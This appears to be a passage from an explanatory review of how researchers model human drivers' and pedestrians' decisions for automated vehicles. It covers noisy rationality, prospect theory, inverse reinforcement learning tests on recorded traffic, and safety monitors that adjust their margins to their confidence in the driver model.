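To compare the models on a driving decision, Kwon and colleagues surveyed 30 people in the United States online. The participants imagined that they were returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they accelerated and the light turned red, they would pay a $500 ticket. If they stopped, they would return the car late and pay a smaller fine.

The light turned red 95% of the time in the high-risk condition, where stopping was the better choice on average, and 5% of the time in the low-risk condition, where accelerating was better. Some questions stated the probability, others gave a track record (the light had turned red for 19 of the last 380 cars that accelerated), and others gave no figure. Participants answered first with an eight-second limit and then with no limit.

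Most participants chose to stop in every condition, including those where the light almost never turned red. Misunderstanding the task does not explain this, because they picked the better option in 93% of trials on control questions where one option was much better than the other.

Kwon and colleagues scored each model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed and predicted shares of people who stopped. The divergence is zero for a perfect prediction, and they report its logarithm, so lower scores are better. Across all conditions, the prospect-theory model averaged −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. The prospect-theory model's advantage came entirely from the low-risk condition, since the two models did about equally well in the high-risk condition, where most people made the better choice.

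The reported p-values are below 0.001, but they provide little evidence about whether another 30 drivers would answer in the same way. In a later survey of 50 people, the corresponding test has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 sets of parameters that Kwon and colleagues sampled for each model, not the number of participants. The tests therefore appear to show only that the fitting procedure reliably separates the models on these answers.

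It is also unclear what mistake the participants made, if any. In the fitted prospect-theory model, they stop because they exaggerate both the chance of a red light and the cost of running it. But someone who thinks running a red light is dangerous or wrong, and not just expensive, would also stop at a 5% risk and could be rational to do so. In that case, the ordinary model failed because the goals it assigned to the participants were wrong.

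The direction of the error matters for safety. Kwon and colleagues introduce their study with an automated car waiting to turn left while an oncoming driver speeds up to beat the light. Their participants made the opposite error and stopped when they should have gone, which is less dangerous for a waiting car. The study also showed that prospect theory can fit overly aggressive drivers, but it did so with simulated choices.

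### Close calls and small chances

The later survey was about building a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it averaged 21. Participants overwhelmingly chose the stable tower. The noisily rational model scored −1.3. If the logarithms are natural, a 50:50 prediction would get that score when about 85% of people choose the same option. The model had reached the limit described in the $100 example, where it gives both options equal probability.

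Ten people then built towers with the real robot arm. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it often reached for a cup that its partner wanted. With the prospect-theory model, the pairs finished sooner and the arm moved a shorter distance. Better predictions thus improved cooperation, at least in a task where the two options differed by a single point. Kwon and colleagues conclude that close expected rewards are the most important condition for choices of this kind, so their results are most relevant to merges where yielding and going first are about equally attractive.

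Their best evidence that people distort probabilities comes from a smaller study of 17 people, who each had two minutes to find a path through a maze. Twelve chose a 5% chance of 25 points over a certain 2 points, although the gamble was worth only 1.25 points on average. Fifteen turned down the route with the higher average reward because it carried a 5% chance of losing 10 points. Giving too much weight to a 5% chance explains both choices, whereas a utility that flattens as rewards grow can explain the caution but makes the gamble look even worse.

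Kwon and colleagues also fitted each person's parameters on one maze and tested the predictions on another, so a model with extra parameters could not do better simply by being more flexible. The prospect-theory model still predicted the paths better.

### Making the same mistake again

Prospect theory changes which action a modelled person prefers, but the person's remaining errors are still independent of one another. This matters whenever a simulated driver makes many decisions in a row.

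Suppose a modelled driver decides five times a second whether to brake, with an independent 10% chance of failing to brake each time. The chance of not braking for a whole second is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If instead one driver in ten is looking at a phone and does not brake at all during that second, while the others always brake, the chance is one in ten. Drivers brake in 90% of individual decisions in both cases, so a modeller who counts only those decisions would fit the same β to both.

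*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, by Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan, deals with errors that persist in this way. In one of its examples, a person walks to work by a longer route, A, four days in a row. If we already know that the person's goal is a short walk, those four days don't change the ordinary Boltzmann model's prediction, which for the fifth day is still the shortest route, B.

In the version of the formula that Laidlaw and Dragan use, a policy π, or complete rule for what to do in every situation, has the probability

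P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π))

where J(π) is the total reward that a person can expect from following it. Good policies start out more probable than bad ones. Each action that the person takes then raises the probability of the policies that make this action likely, so after four days on route A the model predicts route A again. The policies do the same job as the hidden intentions in the earlier mixture model, but the modeller doesn't have to list them, because they follow from the reward function.

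There are too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that turns 1,000 random numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were both good and varied. This step requires knowledge of what people want but no recordings of them.

The new model was tested on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Other researchers had recorded pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts for about three minutes at a time, and the task was to predict each player's next action. The ordinary Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing in any of the kitchens. The new model predicted about as well as one trained to imitate recordings of other players.

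Part of that gap has little to do with repeated mistakes. Most of the recorded actions were "stay" (doing nothing), so a model can score well by predicting it every time. Even a version of the new model with no information about the players' goals scored well by this measure. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, the ordinary Boltzmann model improved but still did worse than both the new model and the imitation model. The new model picked the correct action slightly less often than the imitation model.

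The benefit for cooperation is less clear. Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot cooks to work with partners drawn from the new model, and these robots did better than those trained with Boltzmann partners. But robots that could remember a partner's earlier actions did about as well as robots that could not. All the robots were tested with simulated partners.

A cook returns to the same pot many times in three minutes, but an automated car may meet another driver only once, during a single merge, and so has little time to learn that driver's habits. The lesson applies more directly to simulated traffic, where a driver who misjudges a gap should keep misjudging it rather than make a new random draw a fifth of a second later.

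### Merging until the risk is too high

Some driver models replace the noise with a different account of when people decide. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, object that game-theoretic models treat drivers as utility maximisers who can't communicate, and that most allow only a few discrete actions. Such models may predict who yields, but they don't describe how either driver's speed changes during the interaction.

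Their alternative builds on Simon's satisficing. Each driver has a plan and a belief about where the other car will be over the next few seconds, represented as a set of probability distributions over its position. The plan and the belief together determine how much risk the driver perceives. As long as this risk stays below a personal threshold, the plan is good enough and the driver keeps to it.

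The two drivers influence each other by communicating. If one brakes early, for example, this changes what the other expects and so lowers the risk the other perceives. They can therefore settle who goes first without either working out the other's utilities.

The first version ran only in simulation. It produced both aggressive and cautious merges, and a simulated driver following another car kept a plausible gap even though the model contained no rule about gaps. In *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023), the same researchers compared a fuller version with the behaviour of the nine pairs of people in their merging experiment.

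Both cars in that experiment drove at about 10 metres per second, and the participants took control only when the cars came out of a tunnel 50 metres before the merge point. All 11 starting conditions would have ended in a collision if neither driver had done anything. The participants wore headphones and sat behind curtains, so they could communicate only by moving their cars. Each pair completed every condition ten times, which gave 990 trials.

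In the model, the perceived risk is the probability that the two cars will overlap. The driver makes a new plan when this risk exceeds an upper threshold, and returns to normal driving once it has stayed below a lower threshold for long enough. The thresholds shift with the situation, so that the driver who is behind has more reason to act.

Siebinga and colleagues fitted the two thresholds separately for each of the 18 participants, fitted the shifts to the whole data set and set ten other parameters by hand. They then simulated all 990 trials. The model reproduced several features of the human merges:

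| | Human drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Trials that ended in a collision | 28 | 29 |
| Average gap at the merge point | 4.5 m | 4.8 m |
| Typical pattern of control | constant acceleration, changed at distinct moments | the same |
| Effect of a head start | driver ahead more likely to go first | the same |

The model also reproduced differences between drivers. In one pair, the left driver did nearly all the braking and accelerating, while the right driver mostly held a steady speed. The model reproduced this by giving the right driver a higher tolerance for risk, whereas a model with one average driver would have been wrong about both.

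The model also clearly differed from human drivers in some ways. In a few trials, the modelled drivers misread each other so badly that one came to a complete stop, which no human driver did. The difference in speed between the cars affected who went first less in the model than among people. The gaps varied so much from trial to trial that the model's averages for particular pairs and conditions only loosely matched the human ones.

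The thresholds came from the same experiment, so these results show that the model can reproduce the merges, not that it can predict new ones. Siebinga and colleagues did not run a Boltzmann or game-theoretic model on the data for comparison. They showed that a model can explain these merges without constant utility maximisation, but did not show that every model with that assumption would fail.

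Drivers in the model still optimise when they make a new plan, choosing the best available one for comfort and speed. The model drops the assumptions that drivers optimise at every moment and that they expect others to do the same.

An automated car would have trouble measuring these thresholds on the road. If a driver brakes, the risk was above the driver's threshold, and if not, it was below. Neither observation shows by how much, so a single merge reveals little about how the driver would behave in a tighter one.

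### When another car does something unexpected

Merging drivers usually have several seconds to decide what to do, but drivers who are about to crash may not. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) presents a model of what drivers do when they are about to crash. Several of the researchers work at Waymo, which develops automated vehicles.

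Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their observations close to what they expect and prefer. The model scores each plan by its expected free energy, and lower is better:

G = −Σ (pragmatic value + epistemic value)

The sum runs over the next six seconds. Pragmatic value is high when the driver can expect to keep the desired speed, stay in lane, use the controls gently, keep a safe distance and avoid a crash. Epistemic value is high when the plan will yield useful information about the situation.

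Five times a second, the modelled driver goes through the same steps:

1. The driver sees how large the other car appears and how fast its image is growing. Growth below a certain rate is invisible. At the model's setting, the driver can't tell that a car 1.72 metres wide is closing at 5 metres per second until it is about 63 metres away.
2. The driver imagines 75 possible futures for the other car. Most of them follow the rules of the road, unless the car has already started to break them.
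3. The driver compares the current plan with the best imaginable outcome. The shortfall is the driver's surprise, and it accumulates from one step to the next.
4. If the total surprise is still below a limit, the driver extends the current plan. Once it reaches the limit, the driver samples 100 new plans, refines them over ten rounds and picks the best one found.

Moving the right foot from one pedal to the other also takes the driver 0.2 seconds.

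Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human behaviour in three situations. When a car in front brakes suddenly, the model's response times and braking force came close to published averages from simulators and real roads. They had less detailed evidence about when people swerve instead of braking, so this part of the model remains largely untested.

The data for the second situation came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming car suddenly crossed into the participant's lane. Human drivers completed 21 or 22 runs at each of three crossing angles. When the car cut across steeply, most drivers escaped towards the opposite lane, and when it came only partly into their lane, they typically passed it on the shoulder side. At the angle in between, where the car headed straight for them, most drivers crashed. The model reproduced all three outcomes, but not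 how the timing of people's steering changed with the angle.

Schumann and colleagues tuned 13 parameters by hand to match these two situations. They then tested the model, with the same parameters, on data from a simulator experiment in Guelph, Canada. In that experiment, a car turned right on a red light into the path of a participant who had a green light. Like the participants, the model avoided most crashes when the turning car had first stopped at the line, and often crashed when the car had not stopped. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. This is the strongest result in the study, because nobody had adjusted the model to fit the Guelph data.

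The model's response times varied less than people's. The model represents one driver with fixed parameters, while the data came from dozens of drivers.

### Seven reduced models

To find out which parts of the model mattered, Schumann and colleagues removed them one at a time.

| Part removed | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Gradual build-up of surprise | Reactions far too fast, and most shallow incursions end in a crash |
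| Uncertainty about the other car's path | No crashes with the oncoming or the turning car |
| Time needed to change pedals | Braking begins about 0.2 seconds earlier |
| Judging motion by apparent size | Braking too early when the car in front is far away |
| Limit on visible growth | Nearly the same as removing apparent size altogether |
| Expectation that others follow the rules | Almost no crashes with the turning car, and more in shallow incursions |
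| Value of gaining information | Little change, apart from response times behind a braking car |

None of the reduced models matched people in all three situations as well as the full one did. The variant that removes uncertainty drove better than people in these tests because it committed early to a single prediction, which happened to be right. If the oncoming car had swerved back into its own lane, the same early manoeuvre could have caused a crash.

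Schumann and colleagues also tested whether limited reasoning contributes to crashes, by letting the modelled driver evaluate ten times as many plans. The crash rate fell from 82.3% to 51.6% in the medium incursion and from 6.3% to 3.1% in the shallow one. With 64 runs per condition, however, the drop in the shallow incursion would be only from four crashes to two.

This supports bounded rationality as one cause of crashes, but not the only one, since the simulated driver that considered ten times as many plans still crashed in half of the medium incursions. The other causes were uncertainty about the oncoming car and the expectation that it would return to its lane. We also can't tell from human behaviour how many plans people consider, because the model's overall fit to the human data did not change significantly when Schumann and colleagues varied this number.

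Expecting others to obey the rules is reasonable. A driver who took seriously every path an oncoming car could physically follow would brake or swerve constantly, and removing this expectation makes the model unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. Some of the modelled crashes therefore come from a sensible belief that turned out to be false. Fitting a low β to such a driver would get the behaviour wrong, because the modelled driver would make random errors in every situation instead of reacting late in one.

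The results also support the model's particular mechanisms more than they support active inference as a theory. Removing the value of information from the model made little difference here, and Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that the model without it resembles a standard method from control engineering. This reduced model still describes a driver who looks for the plan with the best expected outcome, but who sees imperfectly, searches briefly and starts late.

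Schumann and colleagues also tested an alternative on the oncoming-car scenario: ADAPT, a neural network that learns to predict road users' paths from recordings alone. It did not capture human behaviour well. They suggest that its training data contained too few critical situations and that its training objective was too simple.

### Harmless crashes and rare drivers

None of the participants in these experiments could get hurt. In the yellow-light survey, the ticket was imaginary. In the merging experiment, a collision paused the simulation for 20 seconds, which was a real incentive to avoid one because a whole trial took only about 16 seconds. Participants still collided in 28 of 990 trials, or about one in 35, a rate drivers would not accept on a motorway. Thresholds fitted to their behaviour may therefore be too tolerant of risk for real traffic.

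Siebinga and colleagues treated collisions as edge cases and left them out of most of their comparisons. That is reasonable in a study of how people normally merge, but the trials that ended in collisions matter most for a safety claim.

Instructions create a similar problem. Participants in the merging experiment had to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, and their steering wheels vibrated when they changed speed. The researchers therefore knew which goals the participants were supposed to have. A driver who is late for work has other priorities, and an experiment that assigns goals can't measure how common those priorities are.

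Unexpected events are hard to study in a laboratory because participants start to expect them after the first one. In the Guelph experiment, each participant faced three conflicts, and response times and crash rates changed as people began to anticipate them. Schumann and colleagues therefore used only the first response from each of the 52 participants, which left 26 responses for each version of the scenario.

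In the version where the turning car did not stop, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any visible reaction. Schumann and colleagues suspect distraction, which their model leaves out. A tenth of 26 is two or three people, so the true share could be much smaller or larger. A reaction that none of the 26 showed could still occur in as many as 11% of drivers. A laboratory would need to surprise about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing something that one driver in a thousand does.

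## Tests against recorded traffic

Recorded traffic avoids some of the laboratory's problems. Cameras on drones and at the roadside have captured thousands of drivers who face real danger, pursue their own goals and mostly don't know anyone is watching. But researchers don't assign these drivers' goals, so they have to infer them from the same kind of recordings they use to test the model.

### Inferring a driver's goals

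Inverse reinforcement learning becomes workable for drivers once the modeller fixes the form of their goals in advance. The modeller lists some features of a driving situation, such as the difference from the driver's preferred speed or the closeness of another car, and assumes that the driver's reward (another name for utility) is a weighted sum of them:

R = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₙφₙ

Each φ is a feature and each θ is its weight. All drivers share the same features, but their weights can differ. A driver with a large negative weight on closeness keeps further away from other cars. Fitting means finding the weights that make the recorded driving most probable, usually under the Boltzmann formula. β needs no separate value because it only rescales the weights.

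The difficult part is the denominator of the formula, which covers everything the driver could have done instead. For a moving car, that is a continuum of paths. A method that Levine and Koltun published in 2012 considers only small departures from the recorded path. If x is a departure in one direction, the reward nearby is roughly R₀ + gx + ½hx², where g is the slope and h the curvature. When h is negative, the Boltzmann probabilities form a bell curve, and the log-probability of what the driver did is

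log P ≈ g²/(2h) + ½ log(−h) − ½ log(2π)

The first term reaches its maximum of zero when the driver's action is at a peak of the reward, and the second grows as the peak gets sharper. The procedure therefore favours weights that put a sharp peak at that action. It compares a lane change with slightly earlier or wider lane changes, but never with staying in lane.

In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh and colleagues (2018) built one of the first planners to use a driver model fitted in this way. For each manoeuvre it considers, the automated car predicts how a driver with the fitted weights would respond, then chooses the manoeuvre with the best combined result for itself. They tested the planner with people driving in a top-down computer simulation, but did not check the driver model against real traffic.

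### Replaying 5,581 lane changes

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), from the Delft group behind the merging simulator, made that check in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*. They replicated the driver model and tested it on highD, which contains drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They used all 5,581 single lane changes to the left in 57 of the 60 recordings. They left out changes to the right because German drivers have to return to the right-hand lane when it is free, and the model has no feature for that rule.

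The model has four features: the squared difference between the car's speed and the driver's desired speed, position within the lane, closeness to the road's edge, and closeness to other cars. The last, called the collision feature, is a bell-shaped function centred on each car, with a standard deviation of 1.4 metres sideways and at least 15 metres lengthwise. Since the drivers' desired speeds were unknown, Siebinga and colleagues used each car's highest recorded speed.

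The procedure found weights for 3,279 lane changes and failed on the other 2,302, or 41%. The speed feature seems to be the cause. In 97% of the failures, the procedure was pushing the speed weight towards positive values at least ten times as hard as any other weight. A positive weight rewards the driver for being far from the desired speed. The reward then curves upwards, so h is positive and log(−h) is undefined.

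Siebinga and colleagues then put an agent, a simulated driver with the fitted weights, into the scene those weights were fitted to. They made the test about as easy as possible. The agent started where the human driver had started, was given the future movements of all the neighbouring cars, and only had to reproduce the human's driving.

| Outcome | Number of agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lanes | 1,318 | 40.2% |
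| Collided | 875 | 26.7% |
| Stayed behind the car in front | 593 | 18.1% |
| Left the road | 493 | 15.0% |

All the human drivers had changed lanes without colliding or leaving the road. If failed fits count against the model, it reproduced only 24% of the lane changes. The scoring was a little harsh in one respect, because an agent that changed lanes and then hit another car counted only as a collision.

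The agents that did change lanes did so later than human drivers. Siebinga and colleagues measured this with the inverse of time to collision (TTC), which is higher when a crash is closer. Its mean at the moment of the lane change was 0.19 per second for human drivers and 0.47 for agents, equivalent to TTCs of about 5.3 and 2.1 seconds. The agents were also an average of 0.85 seconds behind the car in front, compared with 1.05 seconds for humans.

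Both differences are small compared with the variation between drivers (0.30 and 0.23 standard deviations), so a minority of very late lane changes probably explains much of the gap between the means. The agents that stayed in lane tailgated the car in front, whereas human drivers stay near a preferred distance, alternately falling back and catching up.

An average distance error could have hidden these failures. Neighbouring lanes are only a few metres apart, so a predicted path that ends in a collision can lie close to the path the human driver took.

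### How fitting produced drivers who crash

Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the collision feature. To see how, suppose a driver is catching up with a slow truck 40 metres ahead and moves left, into a lane where the nearest car is 20 metres ahead and travelling at the driver's own speed. The move is sensible because the driver was closing in on the truck but isn't closing in on the car.

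The collision feature measures only distance. If it peaks at 1 and has a lengthwise standard deviation of 15 metres, it rises from 0.03 behind the truck to 0.41 behind the car. In the model, the driver has moved towards danger. Fitting can't change the feature's shape, so the only way to explain the move is to give collisions a small weight. If the extra speed is worth 1 unit to the driver, the weight can be at most 1/0.38, or 2.6 units.

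An agent with this weight starts from the same position. Moving left brings an immediate penalty for closeness, while most of the benefit lies beyond the agent's short planning horizon, so the agent stays behind the truck. It should brake as the gap closes, but it hits the truck instead. Driving straight through the truck adds a penalty of only 2.6 units, and slowing to the truck's speed can add more because the speed penalty grows with the square of the shortfall.

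A modeller choosing weights by hand would probably have got the timing of lane changes wrong with this feature, but would hardly have set the collision weight so low. In this case, fitting the model to real drivers made it more dangerous. It also made the weights misleading to a reviewer, because a low collision weight suggests a reckless driver and this one came from fitting the model to a careful driver.

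### Wrong goals or wrong rationality

Siebinga and colleagues blame the features more than the assumption that drivers maximise reward. A different β would not have helped much, because the collision weight is too small compared with the others. They propose replacing distance with a measure that human drivers are known to respond to, such as time to collision. In the truck example, this measure would correctly show that the driver moved away from danger.

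The test doesn't rule out a problem with the rationality assumption, though. The fitting procedure treated people's choices as noisy, but the agents always took the best action they could find. Siebinga and colleagues suggest adding randomness to the agents' choices in future work. The planning horizon is also partly an assumption about how people reason. The agents planned five steps ahead, as in the earlier planner, but each step lasted one frame of the 25-frames-per-second video, so they looked only 0.2 seconds ahead. Squeezing into a slow left lane to overtake a truck later on brings a driver no benefit within 0.2 seconds, so no set of weights can explain the manoeuvre.

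Each agent also learned from a single lane change. More data would have improved the estimates of the weights but would not have fixed the problems with the features. The results are therefore strong evidence against this combination of features and horizon, but much weaker evidence against inverse reinforcement learning for drivers in general. By the same reasoning, a good result with one set of features doesn't show that another set will work, and Siebinga and colleagues want modellers to validate each new set as a new model.

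They also did not test the model inside a controller, so we don't know how many of its errors would have caused trouble on the road. An automated car whose model predicts that everyone will tailgate and change lanes at the last moment, for example, might drive so cautiously that it holds up traffic.

### A better fit on an American highway

Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept noisy rationality and got much better results. Their data came from 15 minutes of morning traffic on US Highway 101. They doubted that the local approximation suited real driving, where people may act imperfectly or have several good options. They therefore gave each modelled driver about 30 candidate paths for the next five seconds.

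Each path combined a target speed, within 5 metres per second of the current speed, with either staying in lane or moving to a neighbouring lane. The Boltzmann formula divided the probability among these paths. Unlike the local approximation, this method compares changing lanes with staying in lane.

The features were also different, with risk depending on the time headway to the cars in front and behind, and another feature measuring how hard other drivers would have to brake. Huang and colleagues fixed the collision weight at −10 because this made the model more accurate than learning the weight from the data. That avoids the failure in the German study, but the modellers, not the recorded drivers, decided how bad a collision is. The fixed weight is one of the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say observed behaviour can't replace.

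For 100 vehicles, half of which changed lanes, the predicted positions after five seconds were off by these average distances:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Separate weights for each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| IDM with a lane-changing rule | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the fitted models, because their error was calculated from the best of their three most probable paths, while the other two models produced only one path each. A model whose top three paths covered staying, moving left and moving right could score well whatever the driver did, so this error doesn't show how well the model predicted which manoeuvre the driver would make.

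The test scenes were also less independent than they seem. Huang and colleagues cut each car's recording of 50 to 70 seconds into 50 five-second scenes, which must overlap heavily. They used 35 randomly chosen scenes for fitting and the other 15 for testing, so most test scenes probably shared several seconds with a scene used for fitting. This overlap mainly benefits the model with separate weights for each driver.

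The scenes also relied on the recorded movements of surrounding cars, which an automated car wouldn't have. When Huang and colleagues used forecasts instead, the error with separate weights rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres.

One of their comparisons supports the view that features matter a great deal. When they removed the feature for other drivers' braking, the error of the model with shared weights rose from 2.68 to 3.41 metres, although the rationality assumption stayed the same. They tested the model on ordinary driving but not on near-crashes.

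### Left turns across traffic

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* reports a good fit for a model in which both drivers choose noisily. In this quantal response equilibrium, a left-turning driver chooses among three accelerations and an oncoming driver chooses among five. The model has 90 weights because those on safety, efficiency and right of way differ for every combination of the two drivers' actions. The data were 819 frames of drone video from two junctions in Florida.

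On the 30% of the data reserved for testing, the model predicted the left-turning driver's acceleration correctly 78.8% of the time and the oncoming driver's 78.5%. However, the researchers kept the parameters from the training round with the highest test accuracy, so the test was not independent. The 819 frames also cover only 27 seconds of video at 30 frames per second. If nearly identical frames from the same turn were in both the training and test data, the test was even easier.

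The researchers then ran 1,000 simulated encounters with random starting speeds and positions. They compared the fitted model with the same model before fitting and with a Nash equilibrium, which assumes perfectly rational drivers.

| Model | Collisions | Average duration |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted quantal response | 19 | 9.11 s |
| Quantal response before fitting | 15 | 9.17 s |
| Nash equilibrium | 23 | 10.20 s |

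The differences in collisions are small enough to be due to chance. Noisy choice made the encounters about a second shorter, but fitting the noisy model to real drivers changed almost nothing. The paper counts the shorter encounters as an advantage, but they make the model more realistic only if human drivers are equally quick. It also doesn't compare the collisions with human crashes or near-crashes from similar starting positions, so we can't tell whether 19 in 1,000 is too many or too few.

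The simulation also partly brings back the problem of averaging different manoeuvres. When a modelled driver is far from the point where the paths cross, its acceleration is mostly the average of the available accelerations, weighted by their probabilities. In one example, the oncoming driver's most probable action is to brake at 2 m/s², but the average over all five actions is braking at only about 0.3 m/s². Averaging produces a smooth speed profile, which the paper presents as a strength, but a real driver might well brake firmly or keep going instead.

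### Pedestrians at a zebra crossing

None of these models includes pedestrians. In *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints*, Wang, Dogar and Markkula (2025) modelled encounters between one pedestrian and one car at a zebra crossing in Leeds. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

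A simulated pedestrian and a simulated driver learned together. Each earned 40 points for getting through, minus half a point per second, and lost 40 for a collision. The driver also lost 30 for failing to yield to a pedestrian at the crossing. Both therefore aimed for the best action, as in a model of perfect rationality, but three of the four variants limited how well they could see, how well they could move, or both.

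With visual limits, the driver and the pedestrian each judge the other's position from its angle below the horizon, with some error, so distant positions are less certain. The pedestrian also sees less sharply away from the centre of gaze and has to choose where to look. With motor limits, the pedestrian can change speed only from one step to the next and is penalised for the effort, while the driver's acceleration changes gradually.

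Wang and colleagues excluded encounters that other road users might have affected, and those in which the two were present together for less than six seconds, leaving 34. They compared the four variants, along with a neural network trained to imitate the recordings, by how far the simulated paths were from the real ones.

| Model | Average error along the path | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 5.17 m | 11.79 m |
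| Visual limits only | 4.60 m | 11.36 m |
| Motor limits only | 5.61 m | 9.41 m |
| Visual and motor limits | 2.87 m | 5.41 m |
| Imitation | 5.92 m | 11.54 m |

Without motor limits, the pedestrian hurried across first every time, and the driver never had to yield. With only motor limits, the car sometimes went first, but drivers who yielded braked too early and too sharply. Adding visual limits made the braking gentler and closer to that of real drivers. The fullest model has more adjustable parameters, but the five models kept the same ranking when Wang and colleagues fitted them to two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest.

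These results suggest that a model that leaves out the limits of human perception and movement can badly mispredict who goes first, even if people choose well within those limits. They don't show that the assumed goals were right. The variants with motor limits also added a cost for walking effort to the pedestrian's reward, so they changed the pedestrian's goals as well as their abilities. Wang and colleagues suspect that pedestrians in the other variants walked too fast because this cost was missing, but they did not test it separately from the mechanics of taking a step.

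Even the best variant usually had the pedestrian go first in encounters where the real car had gone first. A planner that relied on it would often wait for people who were going to let the car pass. Waiting is usually safe, but the model is still wrong about who will go first. The study also covers only a small part of mixed traffic, with 34 routine encounters and no cyclists or groups of pedestrians.

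### Errors that change the outcome

Gustav Markkula, who co-wrote the pedestrian study, has asked which errors in a model of human behaviour change the outcome of an interaction. An error of 2 metres, about the average for Huang and colleagues' best model, hardly matters if it is along the road and the other car is 60 metres ahead. A sideways error of that size is more than half the width of a lane on Highway 101 and may mean that the model predicted the wrong manoeuvre.

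A low average error is therefore not enough. Wang and colleagues cite work by Srinivasan and others on neural networks that predicted paths accurately on average but failed to reproduce human patterns such as changing lanes out of courtesy.

Some researchers test for such patterns directly. In *A Utility Maximization Model of Pedestrian and Driver Interactions*, Lin, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) simulated two pedestrians on crossing paths from 100 combinations of starting speeds. They accepted a set of parameters only if the pedestrian who was due to arrive first went first in more than 80% of the simulations and collisions occurred in no more than 5%, among other conditions. They admit that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but a model that stays close to the real paths and gets the order wrong would still fail the test.

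For an automated car, the outcome also depends on the controller that uses the predictions. Siebinga and colleagues propose setting a maximum acceptable error for each controller, for example by giving it predictions that are wrong by that amount and checking that it still drives safely. They did not run this test because their study had no controller.

Suppose an automated car merges only into gaps it expects to last at least 3 seconds. If the driver model predicts 6 seconds and the true figure is 5, the car merges either way. If the model predicts 3.1 seconds and the true figure is 2.9, the error is smaller, but the car enters a gap it should have refused. If the developer raises the minimum to 5.5 seconds, only the larger error changes the car's decision, so the developer has to repeat the test even though the driver model is the same.

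## Safety monitors that estimate how far to trust the driver model

A margin for error that a developer sets in advance has to suit every driver the car will meet. An automated car can also measure how well its model is predicting a particular driver during an encounter, and leave more room when the predictions are poor. Researchers have built this into safety monitors, which can overrule the car's planner.

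Every monitor relies on some assumption about what the other driver might do next. If it guards against everything that is physically possible, it covers whatever the driver does, but the car may hardly move. For example, a driver in the motorway lane could accelerate into any gap the merging car tries to use, so a car that guards against this waits at the end of the ramp. Roboticists call this the frozen robot problem. If the monitor guards only against actions that are likely under a driver model, the car can merge, but it is safe only if the model is right. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a study of driver assistance in motor racing, describes how early work guarded against the worst case and a later line of research adjusts the protection to the robot's uncertainty about the person.

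### The worst case as a game

Many monitors use a backward reachable tube, the set of all situations from which the other driver could force a collision within a given time, however well the automated car responds. Because the car can still avoid a collision from anywhere outside the tube, the monitor does not override the planner until the car reaches the tube's edge. It then takes the best evasive action.

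Engineers compute the tube by treating the encounter as a game against a driver who is trying to crash. Let g(x) be the safety margin in situation x, which is negative in a collision. The value of the situation is

V(x) = min { g(x), max min V(x′) }

The inner minimum runs over the human driver's possible actions, the maximum runs over the automated car's, and x′ is the situation one step later. For each action the car could take, the driver responds in the most harmful way, and the car picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. The outer minimum keeps the smallest margin reached at any point, so a crash still counts even if the gap widens later. The tube contains the situations whose value is zero or less.

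Suppose an automated car is following a human driver, both at 20 m/s, and can brake at 6 m/s² without any delay. If the human driver can brake at 8 m/s², the automated car needs 8.3 metres more to stop, so a crash is possible from any shorter gap. If the monitor assumes that the driver will never brake harder than 6 m/s², it calculates that both cars stop in the same distance and accepts any gap. If the driver then brakes at 8 m/s² with the automated car 5 metres behind, the cars will crash.

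The size of the tube therefore depends on the limits the monitor places on the human driver. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for automated driving, fixes these limits in advance, while the monitors described below infer them from the driver's behaviour.

### Rationality as a measure of confidence

In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues worked with a small drone crossing a room where a person is walking. The drone's software assumes the person heads for a known goal by the most direct route, with Boltzmann noise. If the person steps around a coffee spill that the software doesn't know about, this sensible detour looks irrational under the model.

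Fisac and colleagues treat β as the robot's confidence in its model rather than as a fact about the person. This avoids the difficulty of separating the person's goals from their errors, because to keep a safe distance the robot has to detect that its predictions are failing but doesn't have to identify the cause.

After each observed action, the software updates its belief b in each value of β by Bayes' rule:

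new b(β) ∝ P(action | β) × old b(β)

About ten values of β are enough. Between observations, the software moves the belief slightly back towards an even spread, so older behaviour counts for less. It then predicts the person's future positions by averaging over the values of β. The predictions follow a narrow path towards the goal when β is probably high and spread out in all directions when it is probably low.

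To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10. When the model was complete, all three did about equally well. With the coffee spill, the adaptive drone generally kept further from the person than the drones with fixed β and also arrived sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three drones kept similar distances, but the adaptive one arrived several seconds sooner.

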